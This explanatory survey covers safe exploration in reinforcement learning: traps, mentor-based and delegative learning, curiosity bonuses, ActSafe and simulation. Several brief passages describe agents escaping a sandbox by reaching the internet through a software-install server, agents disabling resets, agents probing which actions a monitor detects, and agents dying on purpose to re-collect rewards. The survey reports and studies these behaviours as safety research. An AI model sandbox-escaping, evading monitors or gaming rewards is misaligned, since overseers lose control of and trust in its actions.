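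Even with advice, the players needed some trial and error, because they still had to approach the bees they had been avoiding and risk a sting. Those bees turned out to be friendly. A learner that is too pessimistic about an option needs a success to correct it, so it has to risk a failure but doesn't have to suffer one. Failures correct a learner that is too optimistic, but a warning or prior knowledge may do so instead. For example, most people know not to touch a live wire without having tried it.

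Some failures are serious even in childhood. A fall down the stairs can injure a child as badly as an adult, and a busy road is at least as dangerous, so parents put up a gate and hold the child's hand. They also provide food, so a child who spends all afternoon failing to dam a stream still gets dinner. Adults make some failures cheap, prevent many of the serious ones and explain much that the child never has to try. The success of human children is therefore evidence for all of this help together, not for cheap failures alone. A learning agent can get similar help from a *mentor*, the person or trusted policy it turns to when it is unsure.

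## Failures that cannot be undone, and learning with a mentor

A player who loses stickers in a game can win more in the next round, but a robot that falls off a real ledge can't try again unless someone repairs it. Some failures, such as a surgical robot's fatal mistake, can't be undone at all. Theorists have worked out what happens to an agent that keeps exploring where such failures are possible, and what kind of help would let it learn despite the risk.

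### Traps

An environment is *ergodic* if an agent that acts suitably can get from any state to any other with probability 1. A flat without stairs is close to ergodic for a robot vacuum cleaner, because the robot can always drive back to the room it came from. If the flat has a staircase, the robot can fall down it and be trapped at the bottom unless somebody carries it back up.

Most mathematical guarantees about learning assume there are no traps. Researchers usually judge a learning algorithm by its *regret*, the total reward it misses compared with the best possible policy. They want regret to grow more slowly than the number of steps, T, so that the average loss per step shrinks to zero. Christiano's low-stakes bound is an example, since it grows with √T.

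*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses two simple environments to show why traps make such a guarantee impossible without further assumptions. In one environment, action *a* earns 1 point per step and action *b* leads to a state that earns 0 forever. In the other, the two actions are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in can only guess, and if it guesses wrong, it misses out on a point at every later step. Whatever rule it follows, its regret grows in proportion to time in at least one of the two environments.

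Theorists usually avoid the problem by assuming that every mistake is recoverable or that the environment resets after each episode. Others compare the agent only with what it could still have achieved at each moment, so an agent already in a trap isn't penalized for being there. Kosoy points out that algorithms with such guarantees across a wide enough range of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

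Even an agent with a model of its environment can miss a trap if the model predicts only average outcomes. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) describes two environments with identical average predictions. A short cut sometimes leads to an inescapable state in one but never in the other. A planner that uses only the averages must act the same way in both, so it either takes a needless detour in the safe environment or risks the trap in the other. If an episode lasts 100 units of time and the short cut takes 20 units and fails one time in ten, the planner's losses across the two environments total at least 4 units.

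### An agent that must try everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, studied agents with a much weaker guarantee than low regret. An agent is *asymptotically optimal* if, with probability 1,

V*(h) − V(h) → 0

as time goes on. Here h is the history so far, V(h) is the discounted reward the agent can expect from now on, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and V*(h) is the most that any policy could expect from the same point.

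Since both values start from the agent's present situation, an agent in a trap counts as optimal. A robot lying broken below the ledge earns nothing, but no other policy could earn anything from there either, so the gap between the two values is zero. Cohen and colleagues proved that even this undemanding standard is incompatible with caution.

Their theorem has three premises:

- The agent does not rule out any *computable* environment, meaning one whose probabilities a computer program could work out.
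- The agent becomes asymptotically optimal in whichever of these environments it is in.
- In its actual environment, near-maximal reward does not last forever. Cohen and colleagues call this the No Heaven assumption.

Suppose a robot passes the same lever every day. It pulls the lever five times, gets little reward and never pulls it again. Its experience is equally consistent with a world in which the sixth pull brings maximal reward forever. A program could compute that world, so the agent's guarantee has to hold there too. In that world, the robot could achieve a value of 1 by pulling the lever again, but it gets less every day because nothing else it does brings near-maximal reward. The gap never closes, so the robot is not asymptotically optimal. The same argument works for any number of pulls, any sequence of actions and any situation that keeps recurring, so an asymptotically optimal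 agent has to keep trying everything forever.

If an action has a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent has a 37% chance of surviving 100 tries and a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000. Over endless tries, its chance of survival falls to zero. The agent can avoid destruction only if the opportunity to take the action disappears. In general, every event either happens or becomes *inaccessible*, meaning the agent no longer has a recurring, recognisable opportunity to bring it about with even a small fixed probability.

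Cohen and colleagues call an agent *incapacitated* when its own destruction becomes inaccessible, because they reason that a capable agent in the real world always has some way of destroying itself. For example, an autopilot that has no way to crash the plane can't be steering it. A chess program, however, loses no capability by being unable to destroy itself.

The theorem also covers harm to other people, provided the harm would show up in the agent's record of actions, observations and rewards. But it doesn't predict when the harm will happen. An agent could run for years before it tries anything fatal, so an engineer can't use the theorem to estimate how many accidents to expect.

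### Giving up a premise

A designer could avoid the conclusion by ruling out some environments in advance. People do this all the time. One of the three authors wondered as a child whether jumping from high enough would let him fly, but never tried it. But the agent is then only as safe as the knowledge used to rule environments out. Ruling out traps, the most common choice, is particularly dangerous. Cohen and colleagues contrast it with assuming that noise follows a bell curve. Algorithms that assume a bell curve often do only slightly worse on real noise, while an algorithm that assumes every mistake is reversible may fail catastrophically. Even ruling out almost every environment may not be enough, since Kosoy's agent has only two possible environments left and still has to gamble.

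Designers can also give up the guarantee of eventual optimality. AIXI, a theoretical agent, assigns a probability to every computable environment and takes the action with the highest expected reward. It may stop exploring when the likely gain no longer justifies the risk.

Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between two actions. One always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but the agent assigns a 50% chance that this step will never come. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the uncertain action at the start has a value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it, so the agent explores. If it tries the action at step 100 and gets 0, it becomes 99% sure that the action will never give a reward. Another try then has a value of at most about 0.455, so the agent never tries the action again, even if the rewards start at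 step 200.

Such an agent can keep a false belief forever, as in the hot stove effect, but it can also decline an experiment that might destroy it. Whether it declines depends on the probabilities it starts with. If it starts out almost certain that stepping off a ledge is harmless and rewarding, it will step off.

Dropping the No Heaven assumption gains little. Designers could create a heaven by giving an agent the maximum reward forever, and an agent that recognised this could stop exploring without losing any reward. But it would also stop improving, so the designers would in effect have frozen its policy. A heaven would also not protect the asymptotically optimal agents designed so far, including one based on Thompson sampling, because, as Cohen and colleagues note, these agents keep trying everything even when a heaven is within reach.

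### Resets and sealed environments

The theorem assumes that the environment never restarts. Crashes are not traps in a simulator that the trainer can reload after each one.

But an agent that tries everything will also try actions that might interfere with the reset. If some sequence of actions has a fixed chance of disabling the reset or affecting something outside the simulator, the agent will eventually do so unless the opportunity disappears. A sealed environment is therefore safe only if no sequence of actions can do either, which in the theorem's terms means that the trainer has to make the harmful events inaccessible from the start. This is difficult to verify, as OpenAI found in 2026 when its agents sent requests to the internet through a server meant for installing software.

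Parents similarly try to make a child's surroundings nearly ergodic. As Cohen and colleagues put it, "Breaking an arm is fine; breaking a neck is not." But the child eventually leaves home. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that a sufficiently general agent will also meet new situations once deployed. If it explores there, it can fall into traps that its training environment did not have.

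In robotics, researchers may call a state irreversible even if the robot could leave it with help, for instance after pushing an object off the table. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) presents an algorithm that learns to detect and avoid such states and requests help if it enters one anyway. On a set of control tasks, it needed less training data and fewer interventions than existing methods. A person can put the object back so that training can continue, but nobody can undo a fatal crash, so in that case help has to come before the mistake.

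### Letting a mentor explore

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent, *Mentee*, that leaves exploration to a mentor. On some steps, Mentee lets the mentor choose the action and observes the result. On the others, it takes the action with the highest expected reward given its current beliefs.

Mentee decides when to hand over by *expected information gain*, a measure of how much it expects its beliefs to change. Curiosity researchers use the same quantity to reward an agent for exploring by itself. Mentee assigns a probability to each possible combination of environment and mentor policy. If w is the probability of a combination before Mentee watches the mentor and w′ is the probability afterwards, the information gained is

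Σ w′ log(w′/w),

summed over all combinations. Suppose Mentee's only uncertainty is whether the mentor always turns left or always turns right at a junction. If it thinks the two are equally likely, watching once will gain it 1 bit of information. If it is already 99% sure of the answer, the expected gain is only about 0.08 bits, so it is less likely to hand over.

Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees for Mentee. Its probability of handing over to the mentor tends to zero, and in the long run its expected reward is at least as high as the mentor's would be from the same point. The proof relies on Mentee having only a finite amount to learn. If it kept handing over with some fixed probability, it would have to gain information forever. Once Mentee has nothing more to learn from watching the mentor, it can accurately predict how well the mentor's policy would do, and it would switch to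 that policy if its own did worse.

The second guarantee has the same weakness as asymptotic optimality. It compares Mentee with the mentor starting from Mentee's current state, so Mentee still meets the guarantee after entering a trap. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that only the exploration is safe. Mentee may still enter a trap while doing what it believes is best.

They tested Mentee on a 10-by-10 grid. Each square had a 20% chance of containing a trap, which took away 30 points on every step from then on. Dispensers elsewhere gave 1 point three quarters of the time. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee did better than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It also did better than its mentor, because it could aim for the dispensers. It handed control to the mentor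 on about 6.7% of steps. The result shows that an agent can outperform a safe but aimless mentor, though few real mentors know where every trap is.

### Delegating to an advisor

Kosoy's *delegative reinforcement learning* uses a stricter standard. It compares the agent with the best possible policy from the beginning, so the full loss from falling into a trap counts against the agent. The agent can either act or delegate the action to an advisor. The advisor must never enter a trap, and in every state must have at least a small probability, ε, of taking the action that is best in the long run. When every action is safe, even an advisor who acts at random meets both conditions, and the agent still learns to do well.

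The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses about how the environment works and how the advisor behaves. It repeatedly picks one at random, according to their current probabilities, and follows the policy that would be best if that hypothesis were true. Before each action, it checks whether any hypothesis still on the list implies that the advisor would never take that action in the current situation. If one does, the action might lead to a trap, so the agent delegates to the advisor. The agent removes hypotheses that its observations make very unlikely, and as the list shrinks, it can do more by itself.

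An agent with discount factor γ looks ahead roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps. Kosoy proves that regret grows no faster than the ¾ power of this horizon, and the number of delegations roughly as the ¼ power. For a horizon of 10,000 steps, these powers are 1,000 and 10. Each bound multiplies its power by factors that grow quickly with the number of hypotheses. With 100 hypotheses, one factor in the regret bound is 1,000. If the unspecified constant is 1, the regret bound exceeds the greatest possible loss for any horizon shorter than a trillion steps, though the agent might do much better in practice.

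### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

A real agent may never see exactly the same state twice, so it needs a way to apply the mentor's answers to new situations. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) assumes *local generalization*, which means that the mentor's action for one situation is nearly as safe in a similar situation as the action the mentor would take there. If the two situations are a distance d apart, substituting one action for the other changes the probability of avoiding catastrophe by at most L × d, where L is a constant.

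The agent aims to avoid catastrophe over the whole run almost as reliably as the mentor would. Small risks add up over many steps, so Plaut and colleagues require the total extra risk, not just the average, to approach zero as the planned run gets longer.

They first show that an agent that doesn't keep asking the mentor for help at a steady rate is almost certain to cause a catastrophe on some problems, even though the mentor would certainly avoid one. They construct such a problem by dividing the possible situations into many sections. The agent chooses between two actions, and learning which is safe in one section doesn't help it work out which is safe in the others.

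Suppose L is 1 and there are 10,000 sections. An agent that makes a million decisions but asks only 1,000 questions has to guess in at least 9,000 sections. It will make about 450,000 wrong guesses. Each adds an average risk of only 1 in 40,000, but the agent's chance of surviving them all is about 0.001%.

The agent can do much better if the mentor's policy comes from a known set that is simple enough to learn in ordinary settings, where mistakes are recoverable. Plaut and colleagues combine a standard learning algorithm with a rule for asking. If the algorithm proposes an action, the agent looks for the most similar situation in which the mentor chose that action. If even that one is too different, it asks the mentor. The learning algorithm keeps mistakes rare, and the rule limits how dangerous each one can be. With n numbers describing each situation and T decisions, the extra risk of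 catastrophe is at most of the order of

T^(−1/(2n+1)) log T,

so it shrinks to zero as T grows, and so does the share of decisions on which the agent asks.

The 2024 paper dealt only with avoiding catastrophe, which an agent can do without accomplishing anything useful. In 2025, Plaut and colleagues extended the approach to earning reward. Their agent starts in an unknown environment with infinitely many possible states and no resets. It earns nearly as much reward as the mentor would from the same starting state, so any reward it loses by falling into a trap counts against it. Unlike Kosoy's agent, it is not guaranteed to do better than its mentor. Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

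### What a mentor must know, and how often it is asked

These mentors have to act safely, but they don't have to explain the environment or know the best policy. Acting safely takes less knowledge than judging someone else's proposals. Cohen and colleagues point out that a mentor may avoid a dangerous sequence of actions because it is complicated and unfamiliar, without recognising it as dangerous. Such a mentor would be a good example to follow but might fail to block the same actions if an agent proposed them.

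The guarantees are only that the agent will be about as safe as the mentor, so they are worthless if the mentor is often unsafe. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better not to use an agent for a high-stakes task if no mentor for that task is almost always safe.

How often the agent asks depends heavily on how many numbers it takes to describe a situation. In the 2025 result, the number of questions grows roughly as

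T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)).

Leaving out constants and the other factors in the bound gives these figures:

| | One number (n = 1) | Ten numbers (n = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Questions in a million decisions | about 32,000 | about 530,000 |
| Share of decisions | 3% | 53% |
| Decisions before the share falls to 1% | 100 million | 10⁴⁴ |

At ten seconds per answer, the mentor would spend about 90 hours on the simpler task and nearly 1,500 on the other. A camera image contains far more than ten numbers, so an agent that relied on this guarantee would have to ask almost constantly. These are worst cases for an agent that starts with no experience. Plaut and colleagues expect that recorded examples could significantly reduce the number of questions.

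The agent also has to notice when a situation is unfamiliar. The theory assumes that the agent can measure similarity perfectly, which current methods cannot do. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes an experiment with CoinRun, a video game in which the player must reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, and the agent learned to go right. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it.

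They then let agents hand control to an expert and compared several rules for doing so. Two sophisticated methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs did no better than choosing levels to hand over at random. The two best rules were much simpler. Under the first, the agent asked for help when it was not confident in any action. Under the second, it had a fixed chance of asking at every step, so it asked more often on levels that took it a long time. The second rule worked only because going to the wrong place did no harm in this game. An agent that had to avoid a trap might not have had time to ask.

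### Declining to act

When a mentor is unavailable or too slow to answer, the agent can *abstain*, which means doing nothing or switching to a fallback policy. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) studies an agent that chooses at each step between abstaining, which always earns 0, and committing to a policy it has already learned. Committing can earn up to 1 point but can also lose any amount. When the agent abstains, it learns nothing about what committing would have earned.

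Liaw and Plaut assume that the learned policy does well in one fully familiar situation, and that its reward changes only gradually as situations become less familiar. If the reward changes at a rate of at most L, it can fall by at most L × d at a distance d from the familiar situation. They prove that an agent that always commits on its first step can have an infinite expected loss if very unfamiliar situations are common enough. They also prove that if every situation is very unfamiliar, no agent can be sure of learning when to commit, because even one test may lose too much reward.

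The algorithm draws a *trusted region* around the familiar situation and always abstains outside it. It divides the inside into small cells and commits in each one until the results show that committing there loses points. The radius of the region is the natural logarithm of the planned number of steps. If the agent plans a million steps and L is 1, the radius is about 14, so no mistake loses more than about 14 points. The agent still learns by failing, but only where a failure loses few points compared with what it can earn over the whole run.

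Liaw and Plaut prove that the average regret per step tends to zero if each situation is an independent draw from the same fixed distribution. The drawback is that the agent never tests situations outside the region, even if committing there would be beneficial. The agent also has to know L in advance, and if the estimate is too low, mistakes inside the region may be worse than expected. The model also leaves out true traps, such as death, because any single loss in it, however large, is small compared with a long enough run.

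Plaut also describes a test of abstention with language-model agents. The researchers gave 12 models 144 tasks that required software tools, and another model scored the results from 0 to 3 for safety and helpfulness. Adding instructions on when to quit a task raised the average safety score by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. The researchers did not compare this with a prompt that told the agents to be careful, so the option to quit may not have been what made them safer.

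## Curiosity as a drive to explore

A mentor can explore on an agent's behalf only if someone already knows how to act safely. Where nobody does, a trainer can pay the agent to explore by itself. An *intrinsic reward* is a bonus for novelty or for what the agent learns, apart from its success at the task. At every step, the program adds the bonus, i, to the task's own reward, e, and trains the agent on the total:

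r = e + i

The bonus matters most when the task itself rarely gives rewards. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, even a perfect player can go hundreds of steps between rewards. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) reports that an agent moving at random finds the key in the first room once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves that room once every few million.

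### Three measures of novelty

The simplest bonus depends on how often the agent has been somewhere before. If n(s) is the number of visits to state s, the bonus is

i = 1/√n(s)

or, in a version that shrinks faster, 1/n(s). An agent that sees the world through a camera hardly ever meets exactly the same state twice, so programmers replace the count with a *pseudo-count*, an estimate based on how often the agent has seen similar states.

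Another bonus pays for surprise. A neural network predicts what will follow the agent's action, and the agent earns more the further the prediction is from the truth. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, used

i = (η/2) ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

where s′ is the next state, φ(s′) is a list of numbers that describes it, φ̂(s′) is the network's prediction of that list, and η sets the size of the bonus. The network trains on everything the agent sees, so its errors shrink in familiar places and the bonus shrinks with them.

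The third bonus is information gain, the quantity that Mentee used to decide when to call its mentor:

i = Σ w′ log(w′/w),

where w and w′ are the probabilities of each hypothesis before and after the agent sees a result.

### The noisy television

When results depend on chance, an agent can keep being surprised without gaining information. Suppose it can flip a coin that is equally likely to be fair or to have two heads. If the first flip comes up tails, the agent learns that the coin is fair, which is 1 bit of information. It learns nothing more from later flips. But if a network has to predict each flip, with heads as 1 and tails as 0, the best prediction is still 0.5, and its squared error is 0.25 every time. An agent rewarded for prediction errors can therefore keep flipping the coin forever.

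Researchers call this the *noisy television* problem, after a screen of static that no network can predict. Pathak and colleagues point out that visit counts have the same weakness, since every frame of static is a new state. OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction-based rewards* compares the trapped agent to a gambler at a slot machine.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) tested the thought experiment in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*. They put a television in a simulated maze and gave the agents an action that changed the channel at random. The agents learned to reach the goal far more slowly than without the television, though some eventually reached it reliably.

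This can happen even without a television in the environment. In Montezuma's Revenge, the researchers had set the controls to repeat the previous action occasionally, so that agents could not memorise a sequence of moves. An agent with a prediction-error bonus kept moving back and forth between two rooms, because the network could never predict whether the next step would take it through the door. It averaged 400 points, compared with 2,497 for an agent with no bonus.

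Pathak and colleagues address this problem through their choice of φ. They train a network to predict, from two successive states, which action the agent took between them. The description φ keeps only the details that help with this prediction, so it omits leaves moving in the wind. In one test where white noise filled 40% of the picture, the agent still reached its goal every time, while a version that predicted raw pixels did much worse. The method does not help when the agent holds the remote control, because its actions then affect what is on the screen.

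*Random network distillation*, the method in the second 2018 paper, gives the predictor a target that doesn't depend on chance. A *target network* with fixed random weights turns each observation into a list of numbers, and the predictor learns to reproduce the list. The numbers are arbitrary, but the predictor reproduces them more accurately for observations like those it has trained on, so its error measures novelty. With this error as the bonus, the average score in Montezuma's Revenge rose to 8,152, compared with 4,753 for an average human player. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) changes the target to a random draw from a learned distribution to make the bonus more consistent.

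A trainer can also reward improvement in the predictions instead of errors, which is close to rewarding information gain. Burda and colleagues note that this tends to take too much computation at large scale. Training several models and rewarding the spread among their predictions takes less computation. The survey *From Psychological Curiosity to Artificial Curiosity* (2022) lists a bonus of this kind, the variance of prediction errors, as suitable for random environments. Once every model has learned that the coin is fair, their predictions match and the bonus disappears.

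### Agents paid only for curiosity

Pathak and colleagues tested their bonus in a nine-room maze built from the shooting game Doom. The only reward was 1 point for finding a vest, and each attempt ended after 2,100 steps. Starting 270 steps from the vest by the best route, a standard learner never found it, an earlier method based on information gain found it 46% of the time, and the curious agent always found it. Starting 350 steps away, the curious agent succeeded in two runs and the standard learner in none, though each had only three runs.

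In Super Mario Bros., an agent that received only the curiosity bonus and no task reward got through more than 30% of the first level, and it learned to dodge and kill enemies on the way. It stopped at a pit that takes a sequence of 15 to 20 exact key presses to cross. Falling in did no harm, but the agent learned nothing useful from it, because it fell in every time and never received any sign that there was something on the other side.

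Practice on an easy level helped on a harder one. Agents that trained on the first level and then on the second covered an average distance of 466 on the second, compared with 400 for agents that trained only there for the same number of steps. Pathak and colleagues suggest that the basic skills are much more dangerous to learn on the second level. However, the agents that started on the second level reached 456 with longer training, which is too close to 466 to tell the two groups apart.

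Burda and colleagues extended the experiment to 54 simulated environments, including 48 Atari games. Agents trained purely on curiosity, using the better of two ways of describing the screen, scored higher than random play in 75% of the Atari games. In a few, such as Ice Hockey, they could do worse than random. When one curious agent controlled both paddles in Pong, its rallies grew so long that they broke the game's emulator. The researchers think curiosity tends to raise the score because games are designed to keep leading players to something new. If so, the result is little evidence of how curiosity would work in places that nobody designed for a player, such as a warehouse.

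*Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) later cast some doubt on the claims for particular bonuses by testing several with the same learning algorithm. In Montezuma's Revenge, an older pseudo-count bonus did as well as the newer ones, reaching 5,000 points within 200 million frames. However, the comparison left out other techniques that had been critical to random network distillation's score, and most of the original experiments ran for nearly two billion frames.

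### Why the agents avoided dying

The agents in the 54 environments had no penalty for dying, and the researchers even removed the signal that tells a learner when an episode is over. With that signal, an agent that gets any positive reward per step can do well in some games just by staying alive, which would have made curiosity look better than it was. The agents still learned to avoid dying. Death sent them back to the start of the game, which they had seen many times and could predict, so they lost future bonuses when they died.

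This caution depends on where the agent restarts. Suppose an agent has reached new territory 100 steps from the start, where every step earns a bonus of 1, while familiar steps earn nothing. With a discount factor of 0.99, the future bonuses from carrying on are worth 100. If death sends the agent back to the start, it has to walk 100 familiar steps first, and that value falls to 100 × 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37. If the game restarts it at a checkpoint five steps back, the value falls only to about 95. If every restart loads a new level, the value doesn't fall, and an agent that finds its own death hard to predict would gain by dying.

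A real robot driven by curiosity has no reason to be as cautious as the game agents. If it has never been at the bottom of a ledge, its first fall would earn a bonus for novelty. Damage would count against falling only if it left the robot with less novelty to find later, and the robot would have to learn that from experience too.

Curious agents seek out danger even in games. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, once agents had collected all the rewards they could reliably get, they jumped back and forth over a moving skull, slipped between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suggest that the exploration bonus stays high for these moments because they are hard to reach and so remain rare in the agent's experience.

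The same researchers made their agents less averse to dying by counting future bonuses across restarts. If the count stops at "game over", an agent may avoid a difficult jump towards a secret room because the risk is too great. With the change, agents given no game reward explored more rooms, up to 21 of the 24 in one run. The researchers still stopped counting the game's own points at "game over", because otherwise an agent could collect an early reward, die on purpose and collect it again. Making agents less averse to dying is sensible in a simulator, where a death only loses the time it takes to play back to the same place.

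### How many failures a bonus buys

A penalty can discourage a curious agent, but only after repeated visits have shrunk the novelty bonus. Suppose a hazard carries a penalty of 0.2, the bonus is 1/√n on the nth visit, and a safe alternative gives a reward of 0. The first visit gives a net reward of 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. On the 24th visit the bonus is about 0.204, still slightly more than the penalty. On the 25th it would be exactly 0.2, so the agent fails 24 times before it has nothing to gain from another visit.

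Those failures earn the agent about 3.6 points in total, so training rewards them as if they were successes. Halving the penalty to 0.1 raises the number of failures to 99, because the limit grows with the inverse square of the penalty. If the bonus shrinks faster, as 1/n, a penalty of 0.2 deters the agent after four failures.

Raising the penalty therefore prevents failures here, although it could not when the robot on the ledge moved at random. A penalty above 1 would outweigh the bonus from the start, but an agent that has never met the hazard has to fail once to learn about the penalty. The count also restarts at every hazard the program treats as new, so a robot that keeps a separate count for each of the ten positions on the ledge would fall 240 times. It would eventually stop falling, unlike the agents in Cohen and colleagues' theorem, which keep trying everything.

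### Curiosity inside safety limits

A reply to *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, a post about that theorem, argues that an agent can explore safely once it has learned a good model. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) turned that idea into an algorithm that uses curiosity to improve its model and uses the model to keep curiosity within bounds.

The trainer sets a ceiling, d, on the expected total cost of an episode, where each collision might cost 1. The agent starts from a small safe set, a collection of policies already known to stay under the ceiling, perhaps from a simulator or from demonstrations. It learns a model that predicts the next state and also estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The bonus is the size of that uncertainty,

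i = ‖σ(s, a)‖,

where σ(s, a) lists the model's uncertainty about each part of the next state after action a in state s.

The agent looks for the policy with the largest total bonus among those that stay under the ceiling in the worst case still plausible under its model. Suppose the ceiling, d, is 5 and the plausible estimates for a new route range from 1 to 7, so the agent is not allowed to take it. If practice on similar, permitted routes narrows the range to 2–4, the new route becomes available. After a fixed number of episodes, the agent drops the bonus and pursues the task reward under the same ceiling.

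As and colleagues prove that, with a probability the trainer chooses in advance, every policy the agent uses keeps its expected cost under the ceiling. They also prove that, within a finite number of episodes, the agent comes close to the best policy it could safely reach. They assume that the environment responds smoothly to small changes in action and that the model's uncertainty estimates are sound. An individual collision can still happen when the expected cost is under the ceiling.

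In two small simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart, ActSafe explored for ten episodes without breaking the safety limits. A version that relied on the model's average prediction broke them, and so did an earlier curiosity method with no safety rule. ActSafe ended with a somewhat lower reward than either.

The harder tests used camera images and tasks from Safety Gym, OpenAI's set of simulated robot tasks with unsafe areas to avoid. ActSafe broke the safety limits far less often than three existing methods, though one of them earned slightly more reward. On three tasks that gave reward only for reaching the goal, ActSafe did much better than a version without the curiosity bonus and exceeded the safety limit only once.

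A neural network with random starting weights has no information about danger, however, so As and colleagues first let the agent collect 200,000 steps of experience, under 5% of all the data, with no safety requirement. They compare this phase to practice in a controlled or supervised setting, so even this method needs a place where the agent can fail without serious harm before the limits can work.

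### Bonuses for language models

Researchers have recently applied these bonuses to language models trained by reinforcement learning to solve mathematics problems. The difficulty resembles that of Montezuma's Revenge because, as *Count Counts* (2025) explains, the model gets feedback on whether its answer is right only at the end of a long chain of reasoning. The paper adapts visit counts to these chains.

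*Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) argues that simple counts don't suit such a large space of possible answers, and that random network distillation and similar methods require extra networks that are difficult to scale. Its own method compares the language model's internal activity across answers and gives a bonus to those where the activity differs.

*CDE* (2025) pays a model for answers that it considered unlikely. The bonus, B, is the average of −log p over the words or word fragments in the answer, where p is the probability the model gave to each. To stop the model from trading quality for strangeness, the program adds to the task reward, r, only

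min(|r|/κ, αB),

where α scales the bonus and κ sets the cap. If a correct answer earns 1 and κ is 3, even the strangest correct answer earns at most 1.33. If a wrong answer earns 0, strangeness adds nothing to it.

*Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) presents a method that removes more of the conflict by separating exploration from the final training. In tests on three small models and seven mathematics benchmarks, it consistently beat a standard training method with several different novelty bonuses. Even with a very large bonus, the resulting *student* model was better than the model it started from.

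A strange wrong answer to a math problem wastes some computing time and harms nobody. If a trainer used the same curiosity bonus for an agent that runs commands on a computer, the bonus would reward unfamiliar commands, which can do damage.

### Exploration across and within episodes

People add rules such as epsilon-greedy moves and novelty bonuses to training to make an agent explore. An agent can also explore because its policy has learned that finding something out is useful. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, builds on this distinction in *Exploring safe exploration*, using terms from another researcher, Rohin Shah.

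*Across-episode exploration* means trying different things in different training episodes to discover where the reward is. *Within-episode exploration* means learning about the current situation to do better before the episode ends. If the ledge is icy on some days, a trained robot may press one foot on the surface before putting its weight there, because robots that do so fall less often. The designers don't have to add a bonus for this. But stepping off the edge to improve the policy for later episodes only loses reward in the current one, so the designers have to add a rule that makes the robot do it.

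Hubinger uses the distinction to criticise a common definition of safe exploration as avoiding "accidental mistakes". If an accident is something the agent did not intend, avoiding accidents is part of being competent. If it is anything that earns a low reward, every failure in a new situation counts as an accident. Hubinger proposes to define the field's aim as making across-episode exploration less harmful to the agent's reward.

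Shah objects that machine-learning researchers already use the term in the older sense, and that a second meaning will cause confusion. The older sense is also clear enough for present systems if an engineer is the judge. For example, a self-driving car should learn without ever having a collision, and engineers can use what they know to guide its training. Shah agrees that the older definition makes little sense for powerful AI systems, but he asks for an example of better across-episode exploration that wouldn't also count as fewer accidental mistakes. Hubinger replies that he can't give one because the idea of an accidental mistake is too unclear. Shah seems to be right about methods like ActSafe, since an engineer who wants fewer collisions during training can use either description.

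The distinction matters more as agents become more capable. A trainer can set ε to zero or remove an exploration bonus, but neither removes exploration that the policy has learned to do to achieve its own goals. A more capable policy can also carry out longer and less obvious experiments. The robot's test of the ice is harmless, but testing which actions a monitor detects could be just as useful for increasing an agent's reward.

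Hubinger also worries that an agent with its own goal will explore only as far as exploring serves that goal. Suppose an agent trained on small mazes, where a green arrow always marks the exit, learns to seek the arrow. In a larger maze with the arrow away from the exit, it may search very efficiently for the arrow, but it has no reason to try the exit as well and find out which of the two its trainers wanted. Better exploration would then make the agent more effective at the wrong task. Shah answers that an agent uncertain about its objective would have a reason to check. Hubinger accepts this but doubts that anyone knows how to build such an agent or confirm that they have built one.

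Aray, a commenter who worked on Safety Gym, expects the boundary between episodes to fade, since people learn without episodes. Hubinger agrees that the two kinds of exploration may then merge. But whenever an agent experiments, he would still ask whether the training process gave the policy a reason to do so.

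## Simulation and the gap to the real world

ActSafe's limits work only after the agent has practised somewhere it can fail without serious harm. For most robots and vehicles, that place is a simulator. How much the practice helps depends on the *sim-to-real gap*, the difference between how a policy performs in simulation and how it performs in the real world.

### From a simulated robot to a real one

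*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) trained a Go1, a four-legged robot, to walk in any commanded direction, starting with a simulated copy of the robot. At each step, the policy receives simulated sensor readings and chooses how to move the joints, and a physics program works out where the robot ends up. Many copies run at once on a single graphics card, and the program resets any that fall. A policy can practise for 200 million steps in under an hour, which would take a real robot 46 days of continuous operation at 50 steps a second.

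The researchers then copy the finished policy to the real robot, whose sensors supply the same kinds of readings, and measure how well it does. If it does badly, they can correct the simulator or change the training and try again.

Developers of driverless cars often build simulations by altering recorded drives. *The Waymo World Model* (2026) describes how Waymo's engineers can take a moment when a car gave way and simulate what would have happened if it had driven on. They can also move other road users or change the weather. The driving software receives simulated versions of the camera images and distance readings it would get on the road.

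Some simulators are hand-built. Engineers specify the shape, weight and friction of every object, and the program applies the laws of mechanics. Others are *world models*, neural networks that learn from recordings to predict what a machine's sensors will show after a given action. (Developers of language-model agents similarly use cached or simulated websites.)

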